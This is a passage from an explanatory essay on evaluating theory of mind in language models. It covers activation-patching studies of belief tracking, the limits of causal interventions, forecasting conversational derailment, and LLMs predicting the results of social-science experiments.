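To address such worries, the researchers ran further experiments on BigToM, whose stories are more varied and include false beliefs like Noor's. They again found that patching could redirect the model to another item in the same story. In one example, they copied the last token's activations from a story whose correct answer is "thrilling plot" into the story about Noor. Patching between layers 33 and 51 changed the model's answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk". After layer 59, the patch made the model answer "thrilling plot" instead.

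A story about a plot contains no information about what is in Noor's pitcher, so the patch seems to have carried a label such as "the first state", as in the simpler stories. But there are again only two plausible answers, so the patch may have just disrupted the model and made it fall back on the other one. The researchers also switched stories between true and false belief by patching the sentence about what the character noticed, the question, or both. The layers that mattered formed a similar pattern.

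This makes it unlikely that the mechanism exists only for bottles and cups, and it links the mechanism to false beliefs. But Prakash and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, because changing a single element of a BigToM story makes it incoherent, which ruled out many of their experiments. They also found that the model stored the same kind of label in very different parts of its activations in the two sets of stories. If one general belief tracker handled both sets, we might expect it to use the same part. The model may have several similar mechanisms, or the procedure for finding these parts may depend heavily on the stories.

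### A portrait, a dream and a belief

Steele and colleagues looked for the point at which a model separates belief from reality. They found that copying one small part of the model's activations could change "blue" to "red" both for what Anna thinks and for what is true. They also found a second part, at the question, that determines whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one. Replacing this part with one from another story switched the model's answer between the original story's two colours, without bringing in a colour from the other story.

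They also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to derive from what Anna saw. The model stored both kinds largely in the same place. Changing whose action she saw changed the derived answer in 99% of cases but hardly affected the stated one. This makes sense for a system that represents beliefs, because what Anna saw matters only when the text hasn't already said what she thinks.

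But the switch isn't specific to beliefs. A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), tested statements about portraits, films, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. The part of the activations that controlled one kind of context also controlled the others, far better than a random part did. The models seem to separate a flower's real colour from the colour Anna believes it is in much the same way as they separate it from the flower's colour in a painting.

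The companion study used models with about 3 billion parameters. In the first study, models of that size couldn't reliably infer what someone believed from what she had seen. A model can evidently have a mechanism for keeping two versions of a fact separate without being good at identifying who believes which.

A general mechanism can still be part of a mental-state model, just as people presumably use ordinary memory to remember what their friends know. The more important questions are what determines the contents of the record and how the model uses it. The main experiments in these studies test predictions of what a character believes, not of what she will do. The difference matters because, in SimpleToM, models could usually identify that Mary was unaware of the mould and still predict that she would report it.

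### Do other social tasks use the same components?

If a model represents mental states in a general way, it should use some of the same components for different social tasks. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Emergent Social World Models* with theory of mind and pragmatics. Pragmatics is the ability to work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words, such as realising that Dana isn't pleased when she says "Great, another apology".

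Across 48 open models, scores on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets had a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than general language tests did, so the correlation may not be due only to better models being better at everything.

The researchers looked for shared components using a method borrowed from brain imaging. They compared a model's activations on stories about mental states with those on similar stories that didn't require thinking about minds. In one pair, the first story is about Tom, who leaves his keys in a bowl and doesn't see Mia move them, and the second is about a printed bus schedule that is out of date because the times have changed. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a false belief. The researchers selected the units, or individual positions in the activations, that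 responded most differently to the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the model's total. They then set those units to zero and measured how much accuracy fell.

For comparison, they also set to zero an equal number of units that had shown the least difference. Across 20 models, the estimated drops on a log-odds scale were:

| Comparison | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| Selected units removed, compared with the intact model | 0.25 | 0.30 |
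| Selected units removed, compared with control units removed | 0.06 | 0.07 |

For a model that scores 60%, a drop of 0.25 is about 6 percentage points and a drop of 0.06 is about 1.5. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from removing any units at all. The remaining effect is small, though the 95% intervals exclude zero for both groups of tasks.

The researchers also predicted that removing the selected units would harm pragmatics more than general language ability. The estimated harm to pragmatics was larger, but they couldn't rule out that there was no difference. In further tests, removing some of the selected units hurt object tracking about as much as the social tasks. This fits the idea that questions about beliefs rely partly on a general ability to keep track of what is where.

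The effect also depended on which stories Tsvilodub and colleagues used to select the units. Most of it came from stories about false beliefs and economic games. Stories about what speakers intend to communicate should be especially relevant to pragmatics, but they did not produce the expected effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. Some components contribute to both theory of mind and pragmatics, but they may do something much more general than represent mental states.

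### What changing activations can't settle

Patching a model's activations can have a large effect without revealing how the model normally works. The patch may create a combination of activations that never occurs in ordinary use. According to *reward-lens* (2026), *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that some large effects arise because the patch activates pathways the model wouldn't otherwise use. Researchers can check how far the patched activations are from normal ones and distrust large effects that come from unusual values.

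Methods that search for the most effective part to change are especially vulnerable. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to complete a sentence with the right name. Changing one learned direction in a component reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the component's entire output increased it by 8%. When changing part of a component has a larger effect than replacing its whole output, the change may be affecting the model through a pathway that is normally inactive. Prakash and colleagues' main results don't depend on such a search, since patching all the activations at a token also produced "beer". Steele and colleagues rely much more on learned directions, although they compared them with random ones and tested their switches without patching.

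Another problem is that components work together. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the measured effect of patching one component also includes its interactions with the others. In Prakash and colleagues' experiment with labels, for example, swapping the labels at the characters and containers changed the answer only when the activations at the drinks stayed fixed. Someone who ran only one version of the experiment could have concluded that the labels were crucial or that they did nothing, depending on the version.

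A deeper problem with causal abstraction is that several programs can match the same model. The problem is worse if researchers may use any mathematical function, however complicated, to match a program's variables to a model's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) reports over 80% interchange intervention accuracy using such functions on models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In such cases, the accuracy comes from the function rather than the model. Copying activations directly, or using only simple linear directions, greatly reduces this risk.

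Even then, two programs that always give the same answers can't be told apart. Here are two descriptions of what a model might do with Bob and Carla:

- **Program A:** find what the character believes is in the container.
- **Program B:** find what the character put in the container, or could see someone else put there.

The two programs give the same answer for every one of Prakash and colleagues' stories about bottles and cups. If their internal records also match, swapping a record between two of these stories will give the same result in both programs. "Beer" is then equally likely whichever program describes the model, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The result is strong evidence against a copied answer, but it is not evidence against a behaviour rule. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to consider whether the explanations they find are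 unique, and suggest looking for stricter criteria.

More patching of the same kind won't solve this, but patching with different stories could. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) takes a step in this direction with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. It sorts questions about nested beliefs by whether an easier method, such as naming an object's real state or using only one character's belief, would also give the right answer. Patching a model on questions where the easier method would fail can provide evidence unavailable from the other questions.

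The clearest test for Maya would combine a story on which the programs disagree with a question about action. In one run, Tom phones Maya to say the letter is in the bag and she believes him, while in the other she thinks he is joking. Researchers could copy the model's suspected representation of her belief from the first run into the second, then ask where she will look, what she will tell a friend, and whether an empty drawer would surprise her. If all three answers changed to match the copied belief, while the model's answer about the letter's real location stayed the same, a behaviour rule about what she saw or heard would be a poor explanation.

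*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern of results instead of relying on a single patch. Restoring the suspected mechanism should restore the behaviour, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and both effects should appear in new examples. Outside researchers can run these tests only on models whose parameters are available, so Steele and colleagues could study GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 only through their answers.

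## Predicting what real people will do

Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with what real people did, even when they can't see its activations. This avoids some arguments about which answer is correct. If the real Dana forgives the real Lee, researchers can score the prediction against what she did instead of readers' opinions about what she would do.

But real outcomes are harder to interpret. A writer decides what Maya believes, but nobody can look up what a real Dana believes about Lee. Researchers can ask her, but she may not know why she forgave him. They also can't balance the cues, as a writer can by mentioning the bag first in half the stories. Long apologies, old friendships and forgiveness occur together in whatever proportions they happen to, so a cue can predict Dana's response very well without affecting it.

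### Lee's long apology

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 apologies, half from close friends of the recipient and half from acquaintances. Close friends write long apologies 80% of the time, and acquaintances 20% of the time. These are the (invented) rates of forgiveness:

| Who apologises | Long apology | Short apology |
|---|---|---|
| Close friend | 90% (360 of 400) | 88% (88 of 100) |
| Acquaintance | 32% (32 of 100) | 30% (120 of 400) |
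| Everyone | 78.4% (392 of 500) | 41.6% (208 of 500) |

Overall, recipients forgive people who write long apologies 37 percentage points more often than people who write short ones. The gap is just 2 points among close friends and 2 points among acquaintances. The overall gap is so large mostly because close friends write the long apologies, and people tend to forgive close friends whatever the length of the apology.

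Length is still useful for forecasting. Someone who predicts forgiveness after every long apology and refusal after every short one will be right 684 times, compared with 600 for someone who always predicts forgiveness.

Now suppose Lee has written a short apology and wonders whether to make it longer. If closeness is the only thing that affects both length and forgiveness, he can work out the average effect by giving close friends and acquaintances their shares of the whole group, which are one half each:

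P(forgiven | do(long)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.61

P(forgiven | do(short)) = 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.59

Lengthening an apology raises the chance of forgiveness by 2 points, not 37. The forecasts would also fail if everyone started writing long apologies, because the rule would predict that 78.4% of recipients would forgive, and only 61% would.

A forecaster who used closeness instead of length would be right 796 times, which is a large improvement. But "close friends usually forgive" is a behaviour rule, so even this forecaster could apply it without considering what Dana believes.

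### When a Wikipedia discussion turns hostile

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) studied this kind of forecasting with 1,270 real discussions between Wikipedia editors, all of which began politely. The discussions were paired so that one stayed civil and the other ended in a personal attack by one of the first two participants. Both came from the same discussion page, so a system could not succeed by learning that people quarrel more about politics or religion.

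The researchers trained simple statistical classifiers to pick the discussion that would turn hostile, using only the first comment and the first reply.

| Information used | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Number of words | about 50% |
| Participants' experience and anonymity | 51.2% |
| Positive and negative words | 55.4% |
| Counts of individual words | 56.7% |
| Politeness and type of comment | 61.6% |
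| The same, plus an automatic toxicity score | 64.9% |
| Human judgement | 72.0% |

Direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common in discussions that later turned hostile, while greetings, thanks and hedges such as "I think" were more common in those that stayed civil. Even when the first attack came after the fourth comment, predictions based on these politeness cues correctly identified which discussion would turn hostile in 67.4% of 282 pairs. Predictions based on word counts or on positive and negative words did no better than chance on those pairs.

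Rewording a blunt question might prevent an attack if the question would have annoyed the other editor. But an editor who is already annoyed may ask a blunt question and later become abusive, and then better wording would hide the warning sign without reducing the annoyance. When the eventual attacker wrote first, both editors' comments tended to contain warning signs. When the other editor wrote first, that comment looked more normal, and the signs became stronger once the attacker replied. This suggests that the signs partly reveal the attacker's mood, although the other editor's pushback may also make things worse. Zhang and colleagues say that their correlations can't establish what causes hostility, but that randomised experiments could.

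The best classifier without the toxicity score used 50 features and did not represent what either editor believed or wanted. It still correctly classified 80% of the pairs that people got right. People got 72 of 100 pairs right, with each pair decided by a majority of three volunteers. If the classifier's accuracy on those pairs was also 61.6%, it got about 58 of those 72 right, but only about 4 of the 28 that people got wrong. The same cues may therefore have misled both people and the classifier. Among the discussions that both misjudged, the researchers found some that started badly but stayed civil because someone kept their temper or made amends.

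The researchers always tested the classifiers on pages left out of training, so the classifiers could not have memorised the outcomes. But a recent language model's training data might include both the public discussions and the dataset the researchers released.

### Deciding when to raise the alarm

Later systems update their forecasts as a conversation continues. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for comparing these systems under uniform conditions, including a measure of how well they revise their forecasts. In a related project on GitHub, a site where programmers discuss code, *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) has language models summarise how a discussion is developing before they predict its outcome. It compares them with CRAFT, a well-known forecaster from 2019.

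In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) had a language model write several possible continuations of each conversation and based the forecast on how most of them ended. The method beat earlier results on English-language benchmarks. It resembles imagining what the participants will do next, but a model could also write a plausible quarrel just by continuing the conversation's tone.

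Base rates, which Zhang, Chang and colleagues removed by using pairs, matter again when a system forecasts live conversations. Suppose 2% of conversations turn hostile, and a system detects 70% of those but also flags 20% of the civil ones. In 1,000 conversations, it will raise 14 correct alarms and 196 false ones.

*Wait! There's a Way Out* (2026) reports that people playing an online forecasting game raised far fewer false alarms about hostility than the best models. The paper separates estimating the risk of hostility from deciding when to raise an alarm. People's advantage might come from the decision about timing. Someone who waits for one more comment will often see the argument cool down, even if they understand the participants no better than the model does.

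### Predicting the results of experiments

Lee's question was about what would happen if he changed something. Experiments answer such questions by randomly assigning people to conditions. For a persuasive message, the treatment effect is

average response with the message − average response without it

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the treatment effects in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. They asked it to simulate how people would respond in each condition and used the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and matched or beat those of human forecasters.

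Some of the results could have been in GPT-4's training data. But the later version of the study, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), reports that its predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff. That version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

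Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted the results of a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, about the same as the 0.87 achieved by 119 experts. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07.

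A high correlation shows that a forecaster ranks effects well, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong. In a commentary on the 2026 study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Imagine a forecaster that always predicts exactly double the true effect e. Its correlation would be perfect, but its squared error would be no better than that of someone who always predicts zero:

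(2e − e)² = e² = (0 − e)²

Halving every forecast would solve the problem in this example. The errors in real forecasts are less regular, though researchers could still use past results to correct them. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found in *Forecasting Social Science* that human forecasters also overestimated effects on average, and that expertise in a field didn't make them more accurate.

### Results that nobody had published yet

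Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, compared models with simple baselines on results that first became public after the models' reported training cutoffs. The models read researchers' plans for their experiments and predicted the effects without access to the web. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. The errors below are in squared standard deviations of the outcome, so smaller is better:

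| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was about 39% lower than the better baseline's. Memory probably doesn't explain this, because Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier. The models were also asked to flag any results they recalled, and they flagged none for the papers she kept, although they recognised some from papers she had excluded.

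The plans may contain hints about the results, since researchers usually say what they expect to happen and a few plans may report results from a pilot study. Forecasts were more accurate for longer plans, perhaps because they contain more of these hints or because they describe the experiment more clearly. The sample is also small, at twenty-one papers, and a few of them account for much of the total error.

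### Knowing what usually works

A forecaster can predict treatment effects well by knowing which kinds of change usually work. This doesn't necessarily take a causal model, even though the predictions are about what would happen if someone made a change.

Suppose 40 published experiments found that naming the harm in an apology raises forgiveness by an average of 10 points. A forecaster who has read them can predict 10 points for the next experiment and will probably be close. This is knowledge about causes, since it comes from experiments, but the forecaster doesn't need to know why naming the harm helps.

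Now suppose Lee has secretly read Dana's diary, and she has noticed only that he is behaving oddly. If he apologises for "being a bad friend lately", she may well forgive him, but if he names the harm, she learns about the diary. The forecaster's rule predicts that naming the harm will help, whereas someone who keeps track of what Dana knows would expect it to make her angrier.

Vivalt's second baseline averages over every other paper, so a model could beat it by knowing what usually works. A harder baseline would use earlier studies of the same kind of intervention. Vivalt calculated one for an older collection of development programmes by predicting each study's result from other studies of the same intervention and outcome. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, compared with Astra's 0.053 on the new papers, but she cautions that the two samples aren't directly comparable. Applying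 both methods to the same papers would show whether Astra beats an average for each kind of intervention, though Astra might do so by using narrower categories.

### Good answers and bad effects

A simulation can also predict people's answers well and still get the effect of a message wrong. Suppose people's average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without the message and 64 with it. A simulation that gives 63 and 61 is only 3 points off each time, but it predicts that the message will reduce support.

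Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, found large errors of this kind in three small, older models. They used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 climate messages. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were close to those of two simple regressions, at 24.3 to 26.1 points compared with 23.0 and 23.7. But their errors in predicting the messages' average effects were about twice as large, at 8.7 to 9.4 points compared with 4.3 to 4.4. (The regressions had learned from human responses to the same survey, so the models faced a harder task.)

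Improving the predicted answers could make the predicted effects worse. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of answers from similar people, the errors on individual answers fell, but the errors on effects rose in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make simulated and real behaviour interchangeable as "heuristic" approaches. Li and Ji's results show that such an attempt can make predicted effects less accurate, which researchers would miss if they checked only the answers.

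Another prompt asked the models to reason from a person's values and beliefs to their actions. This reduced the errors on effects in 8 of 9 combinations, but it also made the link between beliefs and actions much too strong in GPT-4o-mini's simulated people. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action, compared with 0.39 in the simulation with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values and beliefs.

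The researchers also rewrote some messages to argue for the opposite conclusion. The predicted effects on attitudes generally shifted in the right direction, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. Testing the rewritten messages on real people would show how much the predicted effects on action should have changed.

Simple models trained on human data are a useful standard for judging a language model's predictions. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) suggests measuring a language model's knowledge by how much human data a simple model would need to predict equally well. The language model's success is less impressive if a regression can match it with data from only 20 people than if the regression needs data from 20,000.

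### A model trained on human choices

Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition. The published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, argues that psychology needs models that work across many tasks, since most existing theories cover only one area, such as risky choices.

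The existing theories used for comparison are cognitive models built for particular tasks. They are stronger baselines than guessing because they learn from a person's past choices and rewards. A simpler baseline, such as predicting that people will repeat their last choice, would also be informative.

The two-step task is often presented as a game about space travel. A participant chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other ship's planet. After landing, the participant chooses an alien, who may give them treasure.

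Suppose ship A usually flies to the red planet, but this time it lands on the blue one and the participant finds treasure. Someone who repeats whatever led to a reward will choose ship A again, while someone who uses a mental map of the game will switch to ship B, because it usually flies to the blue planet. Some people mostly use one of these strategies, and others mix the two.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of such claims, reports that Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on this task was 0.51. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. A score of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.60 (e^−0.51). Guessing between two options would score 0.69. If people repeated their last choice 79% of the time, a rule that gave a repeat a probability of 0.79 would also score about 0.51, so the score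 alone reveals little about how Centaur makes its predictions.

When Centaur plays the game itself, it also produces a human-like mix of the two strategies. The critique's objection is that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where each spaceship is likely to lead. But Centaur may have learned to do this in training. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the model or test it on a game where the map changes.

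Centaur's main test used new participants but experiments that were already in its training data, so it could have learned how people usually behave in each one. Binz and colleagues also tested it on altered and entirely new tasks, and those results are better evidence that it can generalise.

Researchers can also remove the instructions from Centaur's input and leave only the record of choices and rewards. The instructions describe what participants are trying to achieve, so a system that works out what people want should normally benefit from them. If Centaur predicted equally well without them, that record would be enough to explain its score. But a system that can manage without some information may still use it when it is available, as Srikanth and Rudinger found with other partial inputs.

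Changing the instructions is a stronger test. Suppose the new instructions tell participants to always choose the left-hand spaceship. Most people would comply, so a model that still predicted they would search for treasure would evidently not be using the instructions. Researchers should also test people on the new version. Even then, a failure wouldn't show how Centaur had succeeded on the original task, as with GPT-4 and the transparent containers.

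Even perfect predictions in the spaceship game would reveal little about theory of mind. A system could predict a participant's choices by estimating what she believes about each ship, but it could also predict them using rules about how people respond to rewards. The game has no second person whose beliefs the participant must consider, so it also can't test whether the system understands how people think about each other.

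### Changing what one person knows

Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, advises researchers to record models' training cutoffs and to test them on new items. Recording a model's forecasts before an experiment begins is safer still, because the results can't be in its training data. This protects against contamination, but length and friendship can still be correlated in new apologies, as they were in the old ones.

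To see how much a model's forecasts depend on the length of an apology, researchers could paraphrase every apology to about 50 words. If accuracy fell sharply, the original length, or something else lost in paraphrasing, had helped the model predict. If it didn't fall, the model might be using nicknames and shared jokes to identify close friends. Neither result would show whether length affects the recipient, because researchers would have to randomly assign apologies of different lengths to recipients to learn that.

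Testing for a mental-state model instead requires changing what somebody knows. Suppose pairs of volunteers share money over several rounds. In one round, a software fault stops Lee's payment from reaching Dana. The organisers flip a coin to decide whether to report the fault to Dana or to another player who has no contact with her. Dana then decides whether to share money with Lee again.

The forecasting model reads about the fault in both versions, and the two descriptions use nearly the same words. Only the person who receives the information changes. Here are some invented results:

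| Who hears about the fault | Danas who share again | Forecast based on the fault itself | Forecast based on what Dana knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Another player | 50% | 70% | 50% |

With 200 pairs in each version, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment could easily detect it. A model would predict no difference if it reacts to any mention of a fault, or if it has learned only that people usually forgive technical problems.

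A rule that predicts behaviour only from what people have heard could still succeed. To test for this, the organisers could add a version in which Dana hears about the fault only from Lee, who has an obvious reason to invent an excuse. The model's forecast should then depend on whether it predicts that she'll trust Lee, not just on what he told her. The organisers could ask her afterwards whether she believed him, and compare her answer with the belief that the model attributed to her before she made her choice. Her answer wouldn't be a perfect record of what she believed.
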